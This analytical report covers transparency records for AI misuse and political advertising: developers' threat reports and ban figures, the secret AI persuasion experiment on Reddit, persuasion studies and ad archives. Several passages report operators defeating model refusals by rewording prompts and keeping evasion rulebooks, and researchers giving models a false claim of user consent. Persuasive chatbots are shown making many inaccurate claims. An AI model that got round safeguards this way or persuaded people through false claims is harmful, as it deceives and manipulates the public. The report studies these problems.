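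A refusal also provides little information about the rest of a campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person had asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. A tally of refusals would count this as a success, but the operations in the status reports did not depend on the refused request.

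### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic's more recent figures count banned accounts. The number has risen very quickly, and since the second half of 2025 the company has named more policies alongside the total.

| Period | Accounts banned | Policies named as grounds for action |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service and supported regions policy |
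| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service and supported regions policy |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and Anthropic published the second in January 2026. The latest edition, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), does not divide the 11.4 million bans by reason. Because the supported regions policy limits where people may use Claude, the total could include students who connected from unsupported countries as well as propagandists. Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods. The company listed the same policies in both, so new policies can't explain the rise, but stricter enforcement of any one policy could. The total therefore can't show whether political manipulation became more common.

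Anthropic also reports 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and 42,000 overturned bans. The overturned bans make up about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of all bans, and neither percentage is an error rate. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 mistakes. If the users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million:

11.4 million × 42,000 / 398,000 ≈ 1.2 million

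The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Narrowing the range would require reviewing a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

European law does not yet provide a public record of refused requests. Anthropic publishes a transparency report under the Digital Services Act, but it covers only the features of Claude that fall under the Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine list risk assessments, audits, data access and transparency reporting among the new duties for ChatGPT's search function, but none of these is a public log of refusals. The Act also does not appear to require a statement of reasons for a refusal, because a refusal does not restrict anything that a user has posted.

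### From full datasets to selected cases

Twitter once published much more about the campaigns it banned. On 17 October 2018 it released over ten million tweets from two influence operations. According to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, more than nine million came from 3,800 accounts affiliated with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory" in St Petersburg, and more than one million from 770 accounts in Iran. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the release, including images and videos, exceeded 360 gigabytes. Twitter continued to publish such datasets over the next few years.

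With an account's complete output, researchers could work out what was typical. ASPI, an Australian think tank, calculated that in one set of 754,367 tweets from Russian-linked accounts, 52% were retweets and 42% contained links. Someone choosing a few striking screenshots would probably pick original posts, and readers would not learn how often the accounts retweeted other people.

AI developers instead publish threat reports that describe cases and show selected examples. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) summarises, country by country, how state-backed groups used the company's Gemini model.

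| Publication | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's datasets | The content, timing and links of the listed accounts' posts | Who ran the accounts, and whether Twitter found them all |
| OpenAI's reports | The public posts and websites given as examples | Prompts, refusals, where users were, and which posts ChatGPT wrote |
| Anthropic's reports | Sample posts, and the websites and accounts it lists | Prompts, refusals, and how Anthropic linked them to an operation |
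| Google's 2025 report | Little about individual campaigns | Nearly all of its account of how groups used Gemini |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) illustrates the difference. It concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies. One, on migration, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. Anyone can compare that article with the original and confirm the plagiarism. But the evidence that Russians promoted the institute comes mainly from ChatGPT accounts that outsiders can't inspect, whose users wrote prompts in Russian and asked the model to hide linguistic clues.

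An archive of prompts would preserve users' false claims along with the facts, so access to it would not settle everything. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes Russian operators who ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny reports that they used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In one, they claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email asking them to hold events that mentioned the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, but the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superior.

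It would also have been hard to judge that campaign's use of AI from its public output. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material seemed to be original research by local employees.

Anthropic comes closest to Twitter's approach in the case of a French advertising agency whose network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 invented news sites. Anthropic printed a sample of the sites and offered the full list of sites and accounts separately. With that list, a researcher could check Anthropic's observation that the sites published almost identical articles on Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. In the Central African case, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic and independently confirmed who was involved.

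Anthropic can see little of an operation after the content leaves Claude. Social media companies see the posts and their audience but not the instructions used to generate them. Neither kind of company can document a whole campaign alone, and Anthropic says it relied on public sources and data from other companies to follow what happened to the content afterwards.

None of these publications shows how common AI-assisted manipulation is. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical ones. Its September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, but the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year and has not publicly explained what most of them did. Anthropic also found that most of the operations' content attracted little or no real engagement. That is encouraging, but the company catches some campaigns before they launch, and those it never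 caught may have done better.

Companies can also have an interest in which cases they publish. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes Chinese-linked accounts that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills and spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI, which builds data centres, had an obvious reason to publicise both. It did acknowledge that the debate about electricity was legitimate and that most of the posts had little or no visible engagement. Still, a reader with only a few screenshots can't tell whether these campaigns were a large part of what OpenAI found or a small part that happened to concern OpenAI.

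### What publication would reveal, and whom it could harm

The main argument for recording rejections is that outsiders can't otherwise measure enforcement, as the gaps in Meta's and Google's records of the Hungarian campaign showed. Rejected requests can also reveal what a campaign's operators wanted before they became more careful. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. A radio listener would have noticed only vague reporting, but the refused request showed that the aim was to put particular people in danger.

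The same case shows why publishing refused requests in full would be reckless, since the record would name the people the model had refused to name. The Malaysian operation produced invented allegations against an opposition politician, and Anthropic sensibly described them without repeating them. The danger is smaller for an ad that millions have already seen. Journalists may need the exact wording to rebut it, and putting a warning in front of the content, as Facebook did in 2018, can limit further exposure.

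A detailed log could also help people evade safeguards. If it showed a refused prompt next to the version that worked, as in the flat-tax trials with GPT-5.6-terra, other users could copy the change. Some operators would study it. The Chinese-linked group in OpenAI's June report had analysed Facebook's reporting mechanisms to avoid disruption, and Anthropic found operators who kept shared files of evasion rules, including one who was preparing a course on the workflow. Experienced operators already learn from each refusal, so a public log would mostly help beginners. Delaying publication would reduce that help, particularly if the developer had fixed the weakness by then.

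Naming the people linked to banned accounts or campaigns can harm those who did nothing wrong. If Anthropic had published every banned user's name, it would have made false accusations in the 42,000 cases where it overturned the ban. The employees of the Russian research centre in Latin America apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI also found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the Burke Institute, but it could not determine their relationship with the Russian operators and did not name them. Twitter had dealt with this risk by disguising the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers in the public version of its data.

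These risks differ too much across the five events for one rule to cover them all. The case for publication is strongest for paid ads that ran, because advertisers chose to show them to the public. Totals of refused requests would be useful if developers published them with the total number of requests, the number of repeat attempts and a tested error rate. Independent reviewers could examine a sample of the refused requests in private. Bans need similar sampling before anyone treats them as proof of wrongdoing.

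The case for public archiving is weakest for discarded drafts. A campaign that generates a deceptive ad and decides not to run it has done what the public would want. Publishing the draft would punish that decision, and the campaign could avoid exposure next time by using a local model, which leaves no record with anyone else.

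## Persuasion in private conversations with chatbots

Both the user and the company that runs a commercial chatbot usually have a copy of their conversation. Unlike a request that the chatbot refused, the conversation has reached its audience and may have changed the user's mind. But an archive built for ads has no good way to publish private conversations.

Each chatbot conversation is different, often nobody has paid to place the content, and the user writes one side of the exchange. If a user asks about immigration and mentions losing a job at a local hospital, the chatbot may build its argument around the hospital. Deleting the user's messages from an archive would not protect the user's privacy in that case.

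Political campaigns and covert influence operations are already using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, according to reports cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025). Anyone could read the comments, so they should have been much easier to record than private messages.

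Language models wrote the Reddit comments, and the researchers checked each one for harmful content before posting it. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could suit them. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes dozens of accounts, including ones that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments, and iAfrica reports over 1,700.

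The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment afterwards, as a planned "disclosure step", and the moderators told users on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that telling users would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators objected to the deception and the lack of consent. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed to it.

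A draft of the findings reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, and that personalised comments did little better than generic ones. The researchers could measure this because the forum's users publicly mark replies that change their view. A mark does not show whether the change lasted, and the draft never became a finished paper that other researchers could check. The university first refused to block publication, saying that doing so would be disproportionate. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

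The public record depends on people who had no duty to preserve it. The moderators published a list of the accounts, all of which Reddit has suspended. When the draft disappeared from public view on 30 April, Retraction Watch replaced the dead link in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) with a copy it had downloaded. The researchers presumably still have the full set of comments, since they reviewed every one. But no archive was responsible for keeping the comments with the instructions that produced them, so outsiders studying the case have to piece it together from the forum, press reports and saved copies.

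### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Controlled experiments provide better evidence on persuasion because participants agree to take part and researchers can compare them with a control group. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

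The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with the control group, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average, though many people had expected chatbots to persuade by exploiting what they know about each user. Telling a model to present facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to moral values or listen carefully worked less well than the basic instruction. Conversations with more factual claims generally changed opinions more.

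The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | 12.5 percentage points fewer |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | 62% instead of 78% for GPT-4o (March 2025) |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | +2.3 points | 2.2 percentage points fewer |

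Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Its accuracy scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). In the most persuasive conversations, the models made 22.1 claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. Multiplying these averages gives a rough number of false claims per conversation:

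Most persuasive: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

Average: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

A person in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore received about seven times as many false claims. The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than the reason the conversations were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces a lot of evidence quickly probably makes more mistakes.

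This makes it hard to judge a chatbot by its instructions. Telling GPT-4o to "use facts and evidence", which sounds like a safeguard, lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points. The model version also matters, since two releases under the same name differed almost as much. An outsider would need to see what a chatbot told people, or at least be able to run the same model with the same instructions.

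### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

The strongest follow-up compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. AI also moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

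Speed appears to explain most of the gap. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When their replies were limited to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. In another experiment, people gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI than after talking to a canvasser.

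These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months after most of the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation may matter little in an election a year away, but nobody knows what happens when people talk to the same chatbot every week. Most people may also be less willing than paid participants to discuss policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the median in these experiments.

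Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. A public record based on users' complaints would therefore miss most of the misinformation, because the people who received it would not know to complain.

### Why the transcripts stayed private

Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts, about one in 800 of their conversations. A policy of the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the research, bars them from sharing the rest. The reasons given in the paper are that transcripts often contain personal data and that a set showing how far each conversation changed someone's mind could be used to train more persuasive models. The 2025 study has public code and replication materials but does not mention releasing transcripts.

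The second danger is real. In the 2025 study, researchers had already trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with a good laptop could run a model of that size.

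But this objection applies less to a public archive than to a research dataset, because a campaign's chatbot does not normally survey people before and after each conversation. An archive of its transcripts would lack the measurements that made the training so effective, though it would still raise the privacy problem.

The 2026 study published the models' instructions word for word, along with measurements computed from the transcripts, such as the number of factual claims. Other researchers can use these to check the statistics without reading anyone's conversation. But without the transcripts, they can't find false claims that the software missed or judge whether a technically accurate argument was misleading.

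### Ads beside ChatGPT's answers

Ads are the part of a chatbot service most like what existing archives record. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see them.

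An advertiser provides a headline, a description, an image and a link. It can also add "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product might be relevant. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, explains that the system considers these hints, the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, information from their wider use of ChatGPT. It then holds a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a common version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up:

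Hotel: $3 × 0.9 = 2.7

Airline: $4 × 0.5 = 2.0

The hotel wins despite its lower bid and pays 2.0 / 0.9 ≈ $2.22 per click. Someone reading a record of what the hotel paid would therefore learn little about why a particular user saw its ad.

ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer with a "sponsored" label. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, that advertisers cannot see conversations, and that ads will not appear near politics or health during the test. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reports that OpenAI said it would show ads in the EU only to people who had explicitly opted in.

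An outsider can confirm an ad's label and position from a single screenshot, but testing whether advertisers influence the answers is much harder. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of ads embedded in a chatbot's replies, warns that a model could subtly favour an advertiser's interests without mentioning a brand. An archive would then have no separate ad to record. Earlier research cited in *Ads for Agents* (2026) found that people often fail to recognise ads in chatbot answers even when the answers carry a disclosure.

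OpenAI does not appear to have opened a public archive of ChatGPT ads. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, Article 39 requires it to publish one in the EU from January 2027. That duty comes from the designation of ChatGPT's search function, so it is less clear whether the archive must include ads shown below conversations in which ChatGPT did not search the web. Excluding those ads would make little sense to users, who see the same ads in the same window either way.

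The archive should include the context hints, because they are the advertiser's description of whom it wants to reach. The public could learn a great deal from a hint such as "people worried about debt" without anyone's conversation being exposed. The same is true of the "custom audiences" mentioned in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), if the entry shows how the advertiser selected them.

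Outsiders have already begun to study the ads without an archive. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. An archive might not reveal this, because Article 39 does not require platforms to report the incomes of the people they reach. In a separate test described by Search Engine Land, an ad appeared about once every five questions, sometimes for a direct competitor of the brand the user had named.

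ChatGPT also gives each user a private history of the ads they have seen. Volunteers could donate this history without their conversations, and researchers could look up the ads in the archive months later, as Bouchaud did with X. That would test whether the archive is complete, with much less risk to privacy. None of this would help with a chatbot that argues for a policy without showing an ad.

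### Four alternatives to publishing conversations

Four kinds of record can document unpaid persuasion without making everyone's conversations public. The Zurich experiment is a demanding test of them because its subjects did not know they were talking to AI.

| Record | What it contains | What it would have shown in the Zurich case |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations donated by users | Both sides of real exchanges | The comments, but not that AI wrote them |
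| Summaries by the AI developer | Topics and totals, without the text | Probably nothing, because the experiment was small |
| Test prompts run by outsiders | A chatbot's replies to chosen questions | That a model could invent such identities, but not that anyone had used them |
| The operator's instructions | What the operator told the model to do | The aim of persuading users and a false claim that they had consented |

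Of these records, only donated conversations show what a chatbot said to real people. Donors can remove names first, and researchers can keep the text in a controlled environment. Because people rarely notice false claims, researchers should ask donors for a random selection of conversations rather than the ones that seemed suspicious. During the experiment on r/changemyview, nobody would have known to donate an exchange with an AI. A general copy of the forum would have contained the AI's comments, which researchers could have identified once the moderators had named the accounts. Donations would therefore have helped people study the experiment after its exposure but not discover it.

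A developer can summarise conversations without publishing them. Its software could group similar conversations, describe each group and leave out any group small enough to identify someone. This could show, for example, that many users ask about voting or that one customer's chatbot discusses a single candidate all day. The public would have to trust the developer's categories, as with statements of reasons under the DSA. The 1,700 comments in the Zurich case were spread over about four months, or roughly 14 a day. A group that small would probably be counted under a broad category such as "debate", or be left out because it fell below the minimum size set to protect privacy. A threat report could describe such a case, but only if the developer had noticed it.

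Test prompts do not involve private conversations at all. An outsider asks a chatbot the same questions many times and keeps the answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) did this to study sponsored recommendations, with 12 models, 100 trials for each model in each experiment, and every reply stored. Repetition matters because a chatbot may misbehave only occasionally. If it makes a misleading claim in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one in 100 independent trials is:

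1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 300 trials, the chance rises to about 95%. The method works for a chatbot that anyone can use, but not for one that contacts only selected voters. On r/changemyview, testers had no chatbot to question. They could have posted opinions and waited for replies, but they would not have known which replies came from AI, and insincere posts would have deceived the forum's members too.

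The operator's instructions would have revealed most about the Zurich experiment. iAfrica reports that the researchers used them to encourage the models to disregard ethical concerns and falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. Anyone who read the instructions alongside the moderators' announcement would have seen the problem immediately, whereas the comments alone gave no hint of it. Instructions also contain few or no private remarks by users, although personal details added for an individual reply would have to be removed.

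Instructions are most useful together with test prompts. If a campaign published its instructions and the exact version of its model, outsiders could have their own conversations with the same chatbot and check its claims. These conversations would differ from those of real voters, but the small effect of personalisation in the 2025 study suggests that they would show most of what made the chatbot persuasive. Outsiders could also detect the loss of accuracy that they would miss if they only read an instruction to "use facts and evidence".

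This still requires the operator to cooperate. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions roughly halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, so a campaign has a reason not to publish them. The Zurich researchers would not have published theirs during their study either, because that would have revealed the experiment. They informed the moderators afterwards, which an influence operation would not do. If the operator uses a commercial model rather than a local one, the developer also has the instructions and could disclose them.

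## Whether transparency changed what advertisers and platforms did

An archive does not stop anyone from running an ad. Leerssen and colleagues expect archives to improve accountability through litigation and publicity, which both depend on people outside the platform. Someone has to find something wrong in the archive. The discovery then has to lead to consequences, such as a removed ad, a fine or bad press, that are serious enough to change what the advertiser or platform does next.

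| Step | What would show that it happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks | Published work that uses the archive | Plentiful |
| They find something | Abuses that the platform had missed | Plentiful |
| The finding has a cost | Removals, bans or fines that follow from it | Individual cases, many of them weak |
| The advertiser changes course | Different behaviour from similar advertisers who face no archive | No credible estimate |

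Deterrence can happen without the first three steps. An archive cannot contain ads that advertisers were deterred from running, so only the comparison in the last row could reveal this effect.

### Who looks, and what they find

*News from the ad archive* (2022) examined how print journalists had used Facebook's ad library. They used it for general reporting on political campaigns and to expose disinformation, hate speech and astroturfing (faked grassroots support), but those interviewed were highly critical of its limitations. The study is good evidence for the first two steps, but it does not establish whether the advertisers in those stories changed anything afterwards.

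Consumer groups and fact-checkers also use the library. The British group Which? collected investment ads from it to study misleading advertising on a large scale. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, used data from the library in a report on scam products advertised under misleading sponsor names.

Some of the largest finds come from trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority under the DSA. For *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law*, McNamara, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) watched Valentine Auer, who leads the anti-fraud team at ÖIAT, search Meta's library. ÖIAT is the institute that tested four ad archives in 2026. Using a few dozen search terms, the team had found tens of thousands of ads featuring well-known people, including an AI-made video in which Germany's defence minister promised citizens "secure profits".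 Auer also knew of scam ads that appeared in users' feeds but not in the library, and said the payer's name was usually meaningless.

Many other users want to learn from advertisers rather than expose them. Wenograd's *Facebook Ad Library* (2021) teaches marketers how to model their ads on those of competitors. Practical Ecommerce's *Tools to Monitor Competitors’ Ads* recommends the libraries of TikTok, Meta, Google and LinkedIn for the same purpose. Political campaigns can do this too. After Canada's first federal election under Facebook's new rules, Campaigns and Elections' *How Transparency Rules Lift the Veil On Campaign Strategies* observed that anyone could now see ad strategy decisions that campaigns had once guarded closely.

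Archives can change advertisers' behaviour without a regulator or reporter getting involved, because advertisers can use them to copy rivals. This may be the most common effect archives have, though nobody seems to have measured it. Dishonest advertisers can also use archives to look up which scams others keep paying to run.

### What a finding costs

Exposure sometimes leads directly to a removal. In May 2020, BuzzFeed News found that Facebook was still accepting money for fraudulent face-mask ads, and Facebook later banned the advertiser, according to First Draft's *How to use Facebook's Ad Library to find coronavirus stories*. In October 2025, Meta removed a deepfake video of a British investor as soon as a Greek fact-checking group reported it, but the video already had 12.3 million views.

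Reporting ads in bulk has been less successful. Auer told McNamara and colleagues that Meta often removed a handful of flagged ads within days, but stopped responding to larger batches or said the material was unavailable when it was still online. Meta also limited trusted flaggers to 20 links per report. Debunk EU, a Lithuanian flagger also subject to this limit, had reported more than a million suspected scam ads by the end of September 2025. If every ad needed its own link, that would take more than 50,000 reports.

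BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026) reports a more systematic attempt. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, and 13 consumer organisations flagged 893 ads in 13 countries between December 2025 and March 2026.

| Platform | Response to the flagged ads |
|---|---|
| Meta | Rejected nearly 43% |
| TikTok | Removed 21%; said that another 37% had gone before it could review them |
| Google | Removed 60% |

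The groups decided for themselves which ads were fraudulent, so some rejections may reflect honest disagreement about a loan offer. BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers Annex* (2026) describes two rejections that are harder to defend, in which Meta said the reported link led to the entire ad library. The Portuguese and Slovenian groups that had sent the links denied this. When the Slovenian group wrote back, Meta took the ad down.

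Removing an ad may also do the advertiser little harm. Scammers often run one version for a few hours and then switch to another, and an Irish bank's fraud specialist described more than 50 slightly different versions of a single ad. The network behind the fake "$5,000 per American" video kept using the same patterns after the Tech Transparency Project published them.

Internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained suggest the company's own penalties were mild. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles, which won a prize for beat reporting. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some high-spending accounts could collect more than 500 strikes. Meta banned advertisers only if its software calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud, and it charged other suspected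 fraudsters more for ads. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the higher prices made suspicious advertisers less competitive and that scam reports had declined in tests.

The platform needs a reason to act as well. One document put Meta's revenue from scam ads with a higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, while another expected fines of up to $1 billion. At that rate Meta would earn back the largest expected fine in about 52 days:

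$1 billion / $7 billion × 365 ≈ 52

Stone said the documents gave a selective view of Meta's approach and denied that its policy was to act only when forced. He also called a broader estimate, that scams and other banned ads would bring in 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, "rough and overly-inclusive".

Regulators have fined platforms for keeping bad archive records. Washington State's $24.66 million penalty against Meta and the €35 million part of X's fine were both for missing or unusable information, not for an abusive ad that somebody had found in an archive.

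### What comparisons can show

No credible study appears to have measured how an ad archive changes advertisers' behaviour. One obstacle is that most of the data comes from the archives themselves. There was no public list of Facebook's political ads before it opened its library in 2018, so researchers would need ads that volunteers had collected earlier to compare the periods before and after. They could instead compare countries where Meta keeps all ads for a year with countries where it does not, but they would still need outside data for the ads missing from the archive in the second group.

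The closest estimate concerns disclosure rules for influencers. The Rotman School of Management reports that, in Instagram research co-written by its professor Matthew Mitchell, enforcing these rules raised the total volume of sponsored posts by 12%. Among posts without an ad label, the share that probably had a sponsor rose by 10%, which may be a relative increase (for example, from 20% to 22%). Engagement with posts fell.

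These results are evidence against the idea that disclosure makes hidden advertising rarer. One possible explanation is that influencers accept more sponsorships to make up for lower engagement with each post. The researchers had to infer which unlabelled posts had sponsors, and the rules required labels on posts, not a searchable archive.

*Facebook Political Ads And Accountability* (2020) found that outside groups ran the most negative ads on Facebook, especially when they concealed their donors. Anonymity may have freed these groups to attack, but it is equally possible that groups already planning to attack chose to hide their donors. The correlation fits both explanations, so legislators cannot use it to predict what would happen if donors' names became public.

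The evidence is better for checking advertisers' identities, which Taiwan and Singapore made compulsory. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads in those countries by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger declines over the past year, 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonations. But its figures cover particular kinds of scam, and Taiwan had also introduced fines, a reporting portal and its own AI system for scanning Meta's ads. The figures therefore reflect all of these measures combined, and there is no comparison country to show what would have happened without them.

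Even comparing Taiwan with another country could mislead, because Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to users elsewhere. Suppose Taiwan and another market each have 1,000 scam ads a day. Verification cuts Taiwan's number to 710, and all 290 blocked ads move to the other market, which now has 1,290. A researcher who compares the two would find 580 fewer scam ads in Taiwan and might attribute the whole difference to verification, even though the total across both markets is still 2,000.

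Meta's staff recognised the problem, writing in one document that revenue from the blocked ads was "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that "this would go for harm as well". Scams may also have moved between companies in Ireland. Google began verifying financial advertisers there in October 2024, and the bank's fraud specialist, Paul O'Brien, said that certain scams then became less common on Google but "moved over to Meta". This is one observer's impression, but it fits the pattern in Meta's own tests.

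### Meta and the searches in Japan

According to a Reuters article of 31 December 2025, Japanese officials were upset in 2024 about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser. Its staff realised that regulators were searching its ad archive, the Ad Library, as a "simple test" of how well the company tackled scams.

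Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the library, then repeatedly searched for those terms and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. Reuters does not say that Meta tracked individual officials. Staff removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram as well as from the library, so Meta was not hiding ads that it continued to show.

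The documents nevertheless show that staff wanted to manage the "prevalence perception" of scams and make problematic ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none on its last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the decline in fraudulent ads, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

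Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the Reuters article, reports that staff compiled a list of keywords for each country, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also reports that managers considered abolishing keyword search but feared how regulators would react. Stone said Meta is not considering this.

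Meta made two other changes to the library. Searches now showed only active ads by default, which left out scams that Meta had already blocked. Meta also rechecked every ad that appeared in a search against its rules. A regulator's search could therefore cause Meta to delete ads in the results, and a colleague who repeated the search later would find fewer.

Stone replied that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads and that it was "disingenuous" to suggest otherwise. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform, and said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

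### How the search results can improve more than the platform

Each deletion does remove a scam, as Stone says, but the number of scams in a few popular searches can fall by a much larger proportion than the number on the platform. Suppose 100,000 scam ads are running and regulators' usual searches return 5,000 of them. If staff repeat those searches and delete the scams they find until none are left, the other 95,000 are still running.

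| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads in the usual searches | 5,000 | 0 | −100% |
| Scam ads that those searches miss | 95,000 | 95,000 | None |
| All scam ads | 100,000 | 95,000 | −5% |

A regulator would conclude that the problem had disappeared when it had shrunk by only 5%. Even that drop could be temporary. If the advertisers replaced their deleted ads with new versions that avoid the usual words, the total would return to 100,000, but the searches would still find nothing.

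AI makes new versions of an ad easy to produce, and Meta supplies some of the tools. In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed test ads on Facebook and Instagram that asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week. Meta's Advantage+ feature suggested ten variants, with new AI-made images and different text. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", so a search for the original wording could have missed it.

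Stone's argument that a cleaner library means a cleaner platform would be sound if the regulators' searches were a fair sample of all scam ads. The searches may have been roughly fair at first, but not after staff cleaned up their results. A regulator could get a better estimate by using unpredictable search terms, drawing ads at random from the library, or collecting them from users' screens. Drawing at random from the library would be simplest, but it would miss scam ads absent from the library, like those Auer had seen in users' feeds.

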